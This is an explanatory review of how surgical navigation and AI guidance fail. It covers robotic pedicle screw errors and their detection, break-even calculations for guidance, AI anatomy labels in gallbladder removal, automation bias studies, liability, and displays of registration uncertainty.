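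Even with the frame untouched, the vertebrae can move relative to one another when the patient breathes or when the surgeon pulls muscle aside or presses on a drill. Most navigation treats the scanned part of the spine as rigid. *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement* cites screw deviations of about 3 to 6 mm from movement between vertebrae, and movements of more than 10 mm in a test that imitated surgical handling of tissue. In another study it cites, this movement caused severe breaches in 18% of cases when the whole lower spine was registered as a single piece.

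The spine curves differently during surgery than in a scan taken beforehand, because the patient usually lies in a different position on the operating table. Sommer and colleagues describe software that corrects for this by matching each vertebra separately. It can't correct for later changes, such as when the surgeon alters the curve by inserting a spacer between two vertebrae. Sommer and colleagues recommend taking registration points as close as possible to the vertebra that needs the screw.

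Sloping bone is a particular problem for robots because the drill tip can slide sideways before it bites, even when the guide is aimed correctly. Surgeons call this skiving. Steep entry angles, blunt drill bits and heavy pressure make it more likely, according to *Assessing the Intraoperative Accuracy of Pedicle Screw Placement*, where most of the guide wires that strayed had moved downwards and outwards. Muscle pressing on the guide can push it the other way, towards the spinal cord, as *Pedicle screw placement accuracy of bone-mounted miniature robot system* explains. Sharp high-speed drills and flatter entry points reduce the risk of skiving. Holding the robot's arm still doesn't prevent it, because the tip can move while the arm stays in place.

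A team can also place a screw accurately in the wrong vertebra. Neighbouring vertebrae look alike, and some scanners used during surgery show only a few at a time, so the surgeon may have to count from a landmark outside the image. The misplaced screw would still get a grade A in accuracy studies that assess only its position relative to the walls of the pedicle.

### Signs that something is wrong

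Different failures leave different traces, so no single check covers all of them:

| Failure | What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Knocked reference frame | All later screws are off in the same way | Touching a known landmark with the probe |
| Movement between vertebrae | The error varies from one vertebra to the next | Touching a landmark on the vertebra in question, or a new scan |
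| Skiving | The drill leaves the planned path | Seeing the entry point, or an X-ray of the guide wire |
| Wrong vertebra | A well-placed screw is in the wrong bone | Counting the vertebrae on an X-ray |

In an open freehand operation, the surgeon sees the bone where the screw enters and can feel the walls of the hole with a blunt probe. A soft spot or sudden loss of resistance suggests a breach. These signs don't depend on the registration.

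A minimally invasive approach takes away some of them. The surgeon works through small cuts in the skin and usually can't see the entry point.

*Pedicle screw placement accuracy of bone-mounted miniature robot system* reports that muscle presses less on the guide in this approach. But a robot's guide fixes the direction of the drill, so the surgeon no longer adjusts it by the feel of the bone. Feel may not reveal skiving anyway, because the drill still seems to advance normally while its tip slides.

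Surgeons can still take X-rays with every method. X-rays are good for counting vertebrae and judging depth, but a flat image shows a sideways error less clearly. Nerve monitoring is another independent check, in which the surgeon passes a small current through the screw. If a muscle twitches at a low current, that suggests the metal is close to a nerve. This test won't reveal a screw that has broken through the outer wall towards a blood vessel.

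Some teams check the guide wires before placing any screws. They register a second time with the wires in place and compare their positions with the plan, as in *Assessing the Intraoperative Accuracy of Pedicle Screw Placement*. This shows whether the drill slid, and a misplaced wire is easy to withdraw because it is thin. But the check relies on matching X-rays to the CT, and in the Johns Hopkins experiments, people often accepted a bad match.

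Cho et al. list a preview of the robot's movement as another safeguard. A surgeon can use the preview to catch a mistake in the plan, but not a bad registration if the software draws the preview from that same registration.

The most complete check is another CT scan before the surgeon closes the wound. In *Evaluation of pedicle screw accuracy and deviation from preoperative planning*, such scans showed that 98.3% of navigated screws were acceptable. The scan takes time and exposes the patient to radiation, but it checks the screw's actual position instead of relying on the guidance.

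### Misplaced screws that surgeons caught or missed

*A quantitative accuracy assessment of the use of a rigid robotic arm* gives a rough idea of how many errors surgeons notice. In 127 patients, surgeons placed 726 screws with a robot and repositioned 11 of them during the operation. Four of the 11 were in one patient, whose surgeons opened the wound and moved the screws because of a tear in the membrane around the spinal cord and nerves. Of the screws that stayed in, about 15 were 2 mm or more through the pedicle wall, including four by more than 4 mm.

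If all 11 repositioned screws would otherwise have ended up equally far out, the surgeons caught 11 of about 26 bad screws and missed 15, or 58%. This estimate is crude because surgeons may have moved some screws for other reasons, and may have noticed some of the 15 and judged them harmless. No patient returned to the operating room, so counting only second operations would have shown no problems.

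Surgeons sometimes choose to leave a misplaced screw in. In the Cirq series, they kept some grade D screws that were part of long constructs, and none of these screws came loose.

Studies also count caught errors inconsistently when they report accuracy. The accuracy analysis in the study of 726 screws excluded the four from the patient with the tear. *Robotic-assisted pedicle screw placement achieves high accuracy and narrows the experience gap*, a laboratory comparison from 2026, excluded a robot-guided screw that the surgeon had removed. Of the remaining 127 robot-guided screws, 124 were acceptable, compared with 120 of the 128 placed by hand. This difference could be due to chance.

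Zhang, Fan and Hao (2019), in *Risk factors for robot-assisted spinal pedicle screw malposition*, applied a stricter measure to 874 screws. They counted a screw as unsatisfactory if registration failed or the surgeon had to adjust it during the operation, and they calculated a separate accuracy rate for the screws the robot actually placed. Both rates are useful because the separate one shows how well the robot works once it has passed its checks, while the stricter one includes the cases in which someone had to intervene.

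Freehand errors may be easier to correct. In *Clinical Effects of Oblique Lateral Interbody Fusion*, surgeons corrected six of 174 freehand screws during surgery, but only one of 170 robot-guided screws. The simplest explanation is that the robot made fewer errors, but the freehand surgeons also had a better view because their operation was open. We therefore can't tell from these counts which group caught a larger share of its errors.

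### When guidance does more good than harm

Whether guidance reduces breaches overall depends on how often it is wrong and how often the surgeon notices. Let *w* be the share of screws for which the guidance is wrong, and *m* the share of those for which the surgeon misses the error and follows the guidance. Let *a* be the breach rate with correct guidance, *b* the rate without guidance, and *c* the rate when the surgeon follows wrong guidance. A surgeon who notices the error places the screw freehand, with breach rate *b*.

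The overall breach rate with guidance is then (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × (*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *b*). Guidance wins when this is lower than *b*, which simplifies to:

(1 − *w*) × (*b* − *a*) > *w* × *m* × (*c* − *b*)

The left side is the benefit when the guidance is right, and the right side is the extra harm when it is wrong and nobody notices. *Clinical Effects of Oblique Lateral Interbody Fusion* supplies values for *a* and *b*, since 1.8% of robot-guided screws and 6.9% of freehand screws were not entirely inside the pedicle. The 60% used here for *c* is an assumption, and so are the values of *m*. The table shows how often the guidance can be wrong before it increases breaches, for that freehand rate and for two hypothetical ones:

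| Breach rate without guidance | Surgeon misses half of the errors | Surgeon misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 2% |
| 6.9% | 16% | 9% |
| 15% | 37% | 23% |

For the surgeon with a freehand breach rate of 6.9%, guidance could be wrong for nearly one screw in ten and still reduce breaches, even if the surgeon never noticed the errors. As with navigated control, guidance must be more reliable to help a better surgeon. If the surgeon breaches 3% of pedicles freehand, it has to be right at least 96% to 98% of the time. This assumes that both surgeons have the same 1.8% breach rate with correct guidance, though a very good surgeon might do better.

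The observed breach rate of 1.8% includes any screws for which the guidance was wrong, so the rate with correct guidance was probably lower. It also limits how often surgeons in that study can have followed wrong guidance. If following wrong guidance causes a breach 60% of the time, surgeons can have followed it for at most 3% of the screws, because 60% of 3% is 1.8%.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the Munich trial. With *a* and *c* unchanged, and if surgeons never noticed an error, a breach rate of 12.3% would mean that they followed wrong guidance for about 18% of the screws. Given the freehand rate of 6.2% in that trial, the break-even point would have been about 8%. The two studies may have defined a misplaced screw differently, so the 18% only illustrates how unreliable a robot would have to be to produce such a result.

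The least certain value is *c*. One possible estimate is the 18% rate of severe breaches from movement between vertebrae, which would raise the break-even point to nearly a third even if surgeons missed every error. But this rate leaves out smaller breaches, which the values for *a* and *b* include, so it makes guidance look safer than it is. The true *c* also varies with the failure, since a 2 mm shift may cause no breach in a wide pedicle, while a 6 mm shift will break through almost any wall.

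Counting breaches also treats them all as equally harmful, but wrong guidance can send a screw much further off course than an ordinary manual error can. If breaches from wrong guidance did twice as much harm on average as other breaches, the break-even point for the surgeon with the 6.9% rate would fall from 16% to 8% with half of the guidance errors missed, and from 9% to 4% with all of them missed. Guidance errors also cluster, because a knocked frame can misplace every remaining screw in one patient.

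None of these studies measured how often the guidance was wrong, so they can't show how close an ordinary hospital is to the break-even point. A team can raise that point by catching more errors. If surgeons with a freehand breach rate of 6.9% missed only a quarter of the guidance errors, guidance could be wrong for up to 28% of screws before it increased breaches. Checking early also matters, because a surgeon who finds the error at the guide-wire stage can start again before the screw goes in. A CT scan afterwards may lead to a better-placed screw but can't undo a nerve injury.

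## Using AI anatomy labels during gallbladder removal

Surgeons normally remove the gallbladder through small cuts while watching video from inside the abdomen (laparoscopic cholecystectomy). Many researchers who test AI labels on live video study this operation because its most feared complication usually comes from misreading the anatomy. They rarely have a reference as definite as a CT scan showing where a pedicle screw ended up, so they compare the labels with the opinions of expert surgeons, who often disagree.

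### How surgeons injure the bile duct

The gallbladder stores bile and sits under the liver. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery beside it. In the typical bile duct injury, the surgeon cuts the main duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct. The patient may then need complex repair surgery, and severe cases can be fatal.

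Both ducts run beneath a thin membrane and fat, so at first the surgeon has to infer their course from the surface. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 252 injuries that attributed about 97% to errors of visual perception. It also cites a survey in which specialists in Japan, South Korea and Thailand estimated that misidentified landmarks caused about 60% of injuries.

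The injury is rare. Endo and colleagues report rates of about 0.4% in Japan, where the rate has not fallen for ten years, and 0.15% to 0.3% in the United States. In Sweden, 0.36% of patients had a major injury that needed reconstruction.

### The critical view of safety

In 1995, Strasberg and colleagues proposed the critical view of safety to prevent this mistake. Before clipping anything, the surgeon confirms three conditions by sight:

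- The triangle between the cystic duct, the main duct and the liver is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is detached from the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

Those two structures are the cystic duct and its artery. The surgeon identifies them by where they go, which is safer than judging by appearance. Once the triangle is clear, a surgeon who is holding the main duct can normally see that it continues towards the liver.

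Surgeons could achieve the view in 90% to 95% of operations but often do so in only 10% to 15%, according to Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*. They also write that properly applying the view prevents over 97% of major injuries, citing the same analysis of 252 injuries. It is hard to see how a study of past injuries could establish that figure.

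Surgeons also overestimate how often they achieve the view, which is a strong argument for an independent check. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which operative records documented the view in 72% of cases, but reviewers who watched the videos confirmed it in only 35.2%.

### Models that colour safe and dangerous areas

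Some AI models offer guidance before the surgeon reaches the critical view. The best known, GoNoGoNet (Madani and colleagues, 2022), colours the areas where dissection is safe and those where it is dangerous. Sonoda and colleagues object that the training labels for such zones rest on surgeons' subjective judgement. Their own model marks an "alert zone" defined by landmarks from the Tokyo Guidelines, which advise surgeons to stay on the safe side of a line between two features of the liver. The model also colours the surface of the gallbladder.

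The team trained the model on images from 73 operations. An expert picked 5 to 25 clear images from each, two surgeons drew the outlines, and an expert checked them. They left out blurred images and patients with moderate or severe inflammation. On 100 images from ten other operations, the model's overlap with an expert's drawing was 0.703 for the alert zone and 0.735 for the gallbladder, where 1 is a perfect match. Drawings by a surgeon who had not helped develop the model gave almost the same scores.

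Endo and colleagues' model marks four landmarks, including both ducts. They trained and tested it on 95 operations with mild inflammation, using one surgeon's labels. On a different overlap measure, it scored 0.526 for the main duct and 0.208 for the cystic duct.

### What overlap scores hide

Sonoda and colleagues used intersection over union, the area shared by the label and the expert's drawing divided by the area covered by at least one of them. Endo and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Dice gives higher values for the same match. On a single image, an intersection over union of 0.703 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.83.

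Both scores depend heavily on the size of the structure. Suppose a label is 3 mm off to one side. If the duct is 6 mm wide, the label and duct overlap by 3 mm and together cover 9 mm, so the intersection over union is 3/9, or 0.33. For a danger zone 40 mm wide, the same error gives 37/43, or 0.86. The duct's low score may therefore come from an error that looks minor on the screen, and an error that matters may still leave the zone with a high score.

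The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the error. It is 0.86 whether the label for the danger zone lies 3 mm too close to the gallbladder or 3 mm too far away. The first error leaves the surgeon slightly less room to work. The second makes a strip of dangerous tissue look safe exactly where the surgeon is about to cut. A more useful test would measure how far the label's edge next to the gallbladder is off in the dangerous direction.

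A model's average score can also hide very poor performance on a single structure. *FASL-Seg* (Abdel-Ghani, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard model, tested on video of kidney operations, averaged 0.53 across all categories but scored 0.07 for kidney still covered by other tissue. Gallbladder models have a similar weakness. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) notes that the small structures most important for safety, such as the triangle, remain difficult to locate and outline, and reports results for them separately.

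### Models that score the critical view

Other models judge whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view. Mascagni and colleagues developed early versions and helped build Endoscapes, a public collection of operations in which three experts judged each condition of the critical view. According to the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), models were difficult to compare at first because each laboratory's reference labels were inconsistent and often came from few people or from non-experts.

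SAGES therefore organised a competition with 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each video covers the 90 seconds before the first clip. Twenty surgeons who had passed an exam labelled the videos, with three assessing each one. Thirteen teams trained models on 700 videos, and the organisers tested the models on the other 300. The main measure was average precision, scored out of 100, which is high when the images that a model rates most highly meet the condition.

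| Condition | Videos that met it (of 1,000) | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle cleared | 600 | 85.3 |
| Lower third detached | 395 | 66.0 |
| Two and only two structures | 413 | 59.1 |

Models did worst on the condition most directly tied to cutting the wrong duct. The best overall score was 69.1, compared with 59.1 for an existing model the organisers used as a baseline.

Alapatt and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that the leading models are approaching expert level. Their "lower bound" for an expert is an imaginary surgeon who sides with the minority whenever the three experts disagree. This surgeon is wrong by construction in every disputed case, so outperforming them is weak evidence of how the models compare with a real expert.

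Single-hospital studies report much better results. *The digital scalpel* (O'Keeffe, 2026) describes one in which an AI system agreed with blinded experts in every operation. In another, a system running live agreed with the operating surgeons whenever they achieved the view, and withheld confirmation in every case where inflammation or distorted anatomy prevented it. The operating surgeon's opinion is a weak standard, though, because surgeons so often overestimate how well they have achieved the view.

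O'Keeffe also points out that almost all the evidence comes from planned operations with little inflammation, where a good surgeon least needs help. The SAGES videos have a similar gap, as the organisers excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because it was unsafe to continue.

General-purpose models that interpret both images and text don't solve the problem. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) found that they were reliable at judging whether the view was clear or an instrument was in the way, but inconsistent at assessing the decisive anatomical evidence.

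### When the model confirms a view that experts reject

A model used during surgery has to turn its scores into a decision. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) examined this step in *When accuracy hides risk*, using the SAGES videos. They set a threshold so that their model would wrongly confirm the critical view in about 10% of the videos that lacked it, then ran the model on the 300 test videos.

| Experts' judgement | Videos | Confirmed by the model |
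|---|---|---|
| Majority saw the view | 62 | 29 |
| One of three saw it | 39 | 8 |
| None saw it | 199 | 17 |

The model wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 videos, so its average rate of wrong confirmations was close to the target. But it confirmed 21% of the disputed videos, twice the advertised rate. Only 29 of its 54 confirmations were correct, so a confirmation raised the chance that the view was present from 21% to 54%. That is useful information, but far too little to justify cutting a duct.

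Xiang and colleagues argue that better models can make this imbalance worse. Disputed videos made up 27% of the failures in the training set. If the average error rate on failures stays at 10% while a better model cuts the rate on clear failures from 6% to 3%, the rate on disputed ones has to rise from 21% to 29%. They prove a general version of this result for models that estimate expert opinion with less and less noise.

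The result depends on keeping the average fixed, but a developer with a better model could lower the average instead. The evidence from real models is also uncertain, because the less accurate of the two models in the final test confirmed more disputed videos (12 versus 8).

According to the paper, five of the eight disputed videos lacked the two structures and three lacked a cleared triangle. These conditions may be mismatched, because the paper numbers them in a different order from the SAGES competition. If its data follow the competition's order, five videos lacked the detached lower third and three lacked the two structures.

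A much stricter threshold cut the errors on disputed videos to 2 of 39, but the model then confirmed only 10% of the good views in time, compared with 35% before. No surgeon used the system, so the study can't show whether a false confirmation would have persuaded one. Most false confirmations would do no harm, because most operations without the full view end without an injury.

### How surgeons respond to the labels

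Endo and colleagues tested whether AI labels change what surgeons see. Four experts and four beginners (who had each done fewer than 50 of these operations) watched 20-second clips from 20 operations and drew the two ducts. They then watched the same clips with the labels and could correct their drawings.

Participants changed 43 of 160 drawings (27%). A committee of four surgeons judged 30 of the changes safer, 12 irrelevant to the first cut, and one, made by a beginner, more dangerous. Experts benefited at least as much as beginners, with 77% of their changes judged safer, compared with 62% of beginners' changes.

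The 30-to-1 ratio is encouraging, but it measures caution more than accuracy. The committee counted a change as safer if it moved the main duct's outline towards the gallbladder, since a surgeon who believes the duct is closer will cut further from it. A model that always drew the duct too close to the gallbladder would score well on this measure. The study didn't report separately how people responded when the labels were wrong.

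One dangerous change in 160 is a rate of 0.6%, higher than the injury rate of 0.4%. A badly drawn duct will seldom lead to an injury, but the experiment is too small to rule out a meaningful increase in injuries. Even if all the drawings were independent, the true rate of dangerous changes could be as high as about 3%.

Sonoda and colleagues had ten trainees answer questions about ten operations, each watching half of them with labels and half without. Labels raised the share of correct answers about where to cut first from 58% to 90%, and about the edge of the gallbladder from 70% to 92%. The paper's discussion gives somewhat different figures, 64% to 90% and 62% to 88%, but the improvement is large either way.

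The labels may have made the first test too easy. A first cut counted as safe if it was outside the alert zone, which the AI drew on the screen, so trainees could answer correctly by reading the label without understanding the anatomy. Each trainee also saw each operation only once, so nobody can tell whether a label turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Surgeons have also used labels in live operations. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes ten operations in which Nakanuma and colleagues showed the landmarks on a second monitor, 0.09 seconds behind the main video. The surgeons found the labels useful. Ten operations are too few to show an effect on injuries, because at an injury rate of 0.4%, a surgeon without AI would complete ten with no injuries 96% of the time.

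### What happens when the AI is wrong

None of these surgical studies deliberately showed surgeons wrong labels, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors who read medical images. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did far worse after a wrong suggestion than after a correct one. Correct suggestions may have helped them, so the gap probably overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with having no AI.

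Training may not prevent such errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works. According to the review, the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, so it is unclear how large or lasting the effect is.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI advice turns a correct judgement into a wrong one. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with a real AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the share above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

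The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. But in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold, and these switches introduced more errors (38) than they corrected (29).

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 errors as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. This is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was wrong about a quarter of the images, for example, experts would have made a new error by following it in at least 27% of those cases. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 errors may be ordinary inconsistency between two attempts.

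A ten-second limit raised the average size of these errors from 19 to 28 percentage points but didn't make them more frequent, with 19 in each condition. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

| Study | Judgements with AI | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endo and colleagues | 160 | 30 | 1 |
| Sonoda and colleagues | 100 | Net gain of 27 correct answers | Unknown |
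| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 29 | 38 |

Only the pathology experiment compared each answer with an independent reference, so the difference between the first and last rows doesn't prove that surgeons resist wrong advice better than pathologists.

How far these results apply to live surgery is uncertain. Surgeons may make fewer errors there because they can pull the tissue aside, look from another angle or dissect further before deciding, and a label that is wrong one second may be right the next. But the ducts are hidden when the surgeon makes the first cut, so the surgeon may have little to check the label against, and a coloured zone can draw attention away from the rest of the image. Inflammation makes the anatomy harder to read and probably makes the labels less reliable too.

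Colonoscopy is closer to surgery because the doctor steers an instrument while watching live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI marks raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. A wrong mark in colonoscopy usually leads only to a second look, whereas a surgeon who trusts a wrong "safe" label may cut a duct.

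### Why a rare injury needs a very large trial

The colonoscopy trial could be small because adenomas are common. To compare two injury rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small differences require enormous trials. With an injury rate of 0.4% without AI, the numbers are:

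| Effect of the labels | Injury rate with labels | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent half of all injuries | 0.2% | 11,700 |
| Prevent half of those from misidentified landmarks (60% of the total) | 0.28% | 36,900 |
| Prevent a quarter of all injuries | 0.3% | 54,700 |

The last trial would need about 109,000 patients, nearly as many as the 118,825 who had the operation in Japan in 2023. Surgeons can learn little about the labels' effect on injuries from their own experience. A surgeon who injures nobody in 250 operations with labels would have had a 37% chance of the same result without them.

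A trial could instead measure how often independent experts see the critical view on video. Detecting an improvement from 35% to 50% would take only about 170 patients per group. Such a trial is a sensible first step, but it wouldn't reveal a small number of new injuries caused by wrong labels.

Those new injuries could cancel the benefit. In 10,000 operations, an injury rate of 0.4% means 40 injuries, 24 of them from misidentified landmarks. Suppose correct labels prevent half of those 24, and labels are dangerously wrong in 2% of operations, or 200. If surgeons cause an injury by following the wrong labels in 6% of those 200 operations, they cause 12 new injuries, as many as the correct labels prevent. The 2% and the half are assumptions, and none of the surgical studies above measured how often surgeons would cause an injury by following a wrong label.

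For now, O'Keeffe advises surgeons to treat live guidance as a prompt to check and to use it only in planned operations without inflammation. He considers fluorescence imaging, in which a dye makes the bile ducts glow, the best-validated way to clarify the anatomy in a remote hospital.

### Who is responsible for a wrong label

Hashimoto and colleagues trace the risks of surgical AI to the system, the surgeon and the hospital, and the developer, surgeon and hospital can each bear some of the liability. A developer may be liable for a defective design, or for failing to warn that a model is untested in certain patients. A hospital may be negligent if it adopts an unsuitable system, skips updates or keeps using one that performs badly. Contracts between the developer and the hospital can shift some of this risk.

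Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. They can find a surgeon negligent for following a label that a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised as wrong. This standard is hard to apply when the duct is hidden and the label is plausible.

Ignoring the AI is not legally safe either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public in which doctors who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame if the patient came to harm. They also describe a surgeon who is so sure of the anatomy that he dismisses a correct AI warning and cuts the main duct. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A label that agreed with the surgeon's mistake would strengthen this bias.

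They recommend that hospitals audit each system regularly and that surgeons be certified to use their specific tools. Training should focus on each system's known failures, because practice alone may not reveal its errors. Surgeons should also tell patients what the AI does during the operation and how they will check it.

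## Designing a display that shows when guidance may be wrong

A navigation cursor that is 4 mm off, a misplaced border, or a wrong label usually looks as sharp as an accurate one. Designers could indicate to the surgeon how likely an error is. They first have to decide which error to estimate, then how to display it, when to interrupt the surgeon, and when to hide the guidance.

### Which error to estimate

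The surgeon needs an estimate of the target registration error (TRE) where the instrument is working. The fit at the markers is easier to calculate but a poor substitute.

A simple pass or fail display leaves out too much. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions* covers four studies of automatic checks on X-ray registration, which all sorted results into a few categories such as correct, poor and incorrect. Even the right category can hide a small error that matters clinically. An error of 1.5 mm may be harmless in the middle of a large tumour but dangerous beside the optic nerve.

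The direction of the error matters too. In the earlier example with six markers on the front of the head, the expected TRE was 1.86 mm at a target 100 mm behind them. Most of that error comes from rotation, which moves the target left, right, up or down, but hardly forwards or backwards. Splitting the formula by direction gives a typical error of 1.27 mm from side to side, 1.27 mm up and down, and 0.47 mm in depth.

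If the screen shows an artery 2 mm to the left of the probe, the error would be large enough to eliminate that gap in about 6% of registrations. If the screen shows the artery 2 mm straight ahead, this would practically never happen. Neither a single figure of 1.86 mm nor a round zone drawn from it shows this difference.

### How to compute registration uncertainty

Most registration software returns only the position where the images or points match best, but other positions may match almost as well. If shifting the scan slightly makes the match much worse, there is little doubt about the right position. If the match barely changes, a little noise in the X-ray can change which position the software returns. Registration uncertainty is the spread of positions that the software could plausibly have returned.

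For markers, the TRE formula gives this spread directly. A more general method is to repeat the calculation with slightly altered data:

1. Move each marker by a small random amount, typical of the error people make in locating it.
2. Register again and record where the target ends up.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Use the resulting cloud of positions to estimate the size and direction of the error.

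Neural networks need a different approach because no formula describes their errors. Suh (2026), in *Landmark Detection Uncertainty as a Reliability Weight*, used a network to find pelvic landmarks on X-rays. The software runs each image through the network repeatedly with random variations. If the network puts a landmark in a different place each time, the landmark is unreliable, and the software gives it less weight in the registration or drops it.

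This is safer than deleting the marker that fits worst, because there is evidence besides the mismatch that the landmark may be unreliable. In Fitzpatrick's simulation, deleting the worst-fitting marker made registrations less accurate. The surgeon also doesn't have to interpret the uncertainty. Suh tested the method on real X-rays and on simulated ones generated from CT scans, and found that it made the registration more stable.

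*Uncertainty Estimation for Pretrained Medical Image Registration Models* (2025) presents a way to add uncertainty estimates to networks that are already trained, so developers may not have to build new ones.

All of these methods can miss an error that is the same in every repetition. If the whole scalp has slid 3 mm, for instance, the display may still show an uncertainty of half a millimetre. A network can also make the same mistake each time on a type of patient missing from its training data. The uncertainty estimate therefore can't replace an independent check, such as touching a landmark.

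### Whether the estimate matches the true error

Cho et al. describe 2025 work in which members of their group measured how uncertainty metrics relate to actual registration accuracy. They conclude only that such metrics could give operators an indication of confidence. In the brain surgery data from Shamir and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and measured target registration error (TRE) was 0.37.

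A good uncertainty estimate can correlate only weakly with the actual error. Suppose errors are typically twice as large in one half of registrations as in the other, and the software always identifies which half a registration belongs to. If the errors are normally distributed and equal in all directions, the correlation between the estimate and the actual error is still only 0.60, because some errors in the worse half are small by chance. If errors in the worse half are only one and a half times as large, the correlation falls to 0.42, even though the software still identifies the correct half every time.

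A useful test of a display's uncertainty estimate is whether it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often errors occur. If a display draws a zone that should contain the true position 95% of the time, that zone should contain it in about 190 of 200 test registrations. If only 160 zones do, the display is overconfident, and the zones should be about 30% wider, assuming errors are normally distributed in three dimensions.

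Widening every zone makes the zones correct only on average. They could still be too narrow for patients with swollen skin and too wide for everyone else. Engineers also need to know the true position to run the test, so they usually have to use models or cadavers, where some of the worst causes of error don't occur.

### How to show it

A number showing the error takes up little space, but it applies to only one place, so the software has to update it as the instrument moves. A colour map can show how the error varies across the scan, but it covers anatomy, and if it has only green, yellow and red, it has the same problem as a pass/fail display. A blurred edge suits a tumour whose position is uncertain, but a surgeon may think the tumour itself has an indistinct edge, as some brain tumours do.

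A zone around the instrument puts the information where the surgeon is already looking. For a drill, a cone makes more sense than a circle if the main uncertainty is in the angle, because the error grows with depth. A one-degree error moves the path by 0.5 mm at a depth of 30 mm and 1.0 mm at 60 mm.

Researchers compared four ways of displaying the uncertainty from instrument tracking in a surgical drilling task guided by augmented reality: a cone, a circle, a gauge and a colour. They tested the displays first on 24 people who weren't surgeons and then on four surgeons. Showing the uncertainty improved drilling accuracy by 24%, but the task took 76% longer. Participants liked the cone and circle best.

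The extra time may explain part of the improvement, because people who work more slowly often drill more accurately. The display also increased participants' confidence and trust in the system, which is a benefit only if the system is reliable. Geshvadi (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery*, hopes that showing uncertainty will help surgeons "trust the navigation again" after brain shift, but a good display should also make them trust it less where the scan no longer matches the brain.

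Researchers have worked on showing surgeons the uncertainty in image guidance for at least twenty years. In *Using Registration Uncertainty Visualization in a User Study*, Simpson, Ma and colleagues (2006) presented a way to show registration uncertainty and tested it on a simple surgical task. Siddiqui, Brouwers and colleagues report that there is still limited evidence that such displays change surgeons' decisions. They designed a study of whether showing the uncertainty in maps of nerve fibres affects neurosurgeons' choices and their confidence in them.

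### Uncertainty maps for removing a tumour

A display that shows how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field could help a surgeon decide how close to the edge of a tumour to cut. In *Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization to support intraoperative decision-making during brain tumor resection*, Geshvadi, Dorent and colleagues developed displays for this purpose and used them in a virtual tumour removal.

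NA-MIC, a group that develops open software for medical imaging, describes a game for testing displays that show uncertainty. Players see an MRI scan made uncertain by brain shift and decide at each point whether to remove tissue. The researchers compare players' scores with and without the display.

A simple version of such a game shows how the map could help. Suppose a player gains one point for each piece of tumour removed and loses three for each piece of healthy brain. Removing a piece then raises the expected score only if the chance that it is tumour is above 75%. If the position of the tumour's edge has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the player should stop 1.35 mm inside the edge on the screen, or 2.7 mm inside it if the standard deviation is 4 mm. Next to a speech area, where the player might lose nine points for each piece of healthy brain, these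 margins would nearly double. A player who sees only the edge can't tell which margin to use.

A better score in such a game would show that players had made better use of a known uncertainty, but not that they could notice a registration error the map didn't predict. Scores might not improve, either. When students in Thompson and colleagues' study played a similar game, showing them the expected TRE made no clear difference to their scores.

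### A second opinion from AI

Software can assess whether the alignment is good enough, instead of showing the surgeon how uncertain it is. In many clinics, people still check alignment mainly by eye. *Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration*, a radiotherapy paper, notes that lack of time can make these checks less thorough and less consistent.

The Johns Hopkins researchers who had studied how people check X-ray registrations also trained an AI model to do it. They added explanations of the model's verdicts and compared four ways of judging the same kind of alignment. In the first version of the study, five engineers took part:

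| Who judged the alignment | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People with AI | 71% |
| People with AI and explanations | 68% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The AI clearly helped, but the engineers would have scored about 76% if they had accepted every verdict. They scored 71%, so they were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI. They also often accepted its wrong verdicts. The same people can therefore rely too much on an AI in some cases and too little in others. With only five participants, the small difference the explanations made could easily be due to chance.

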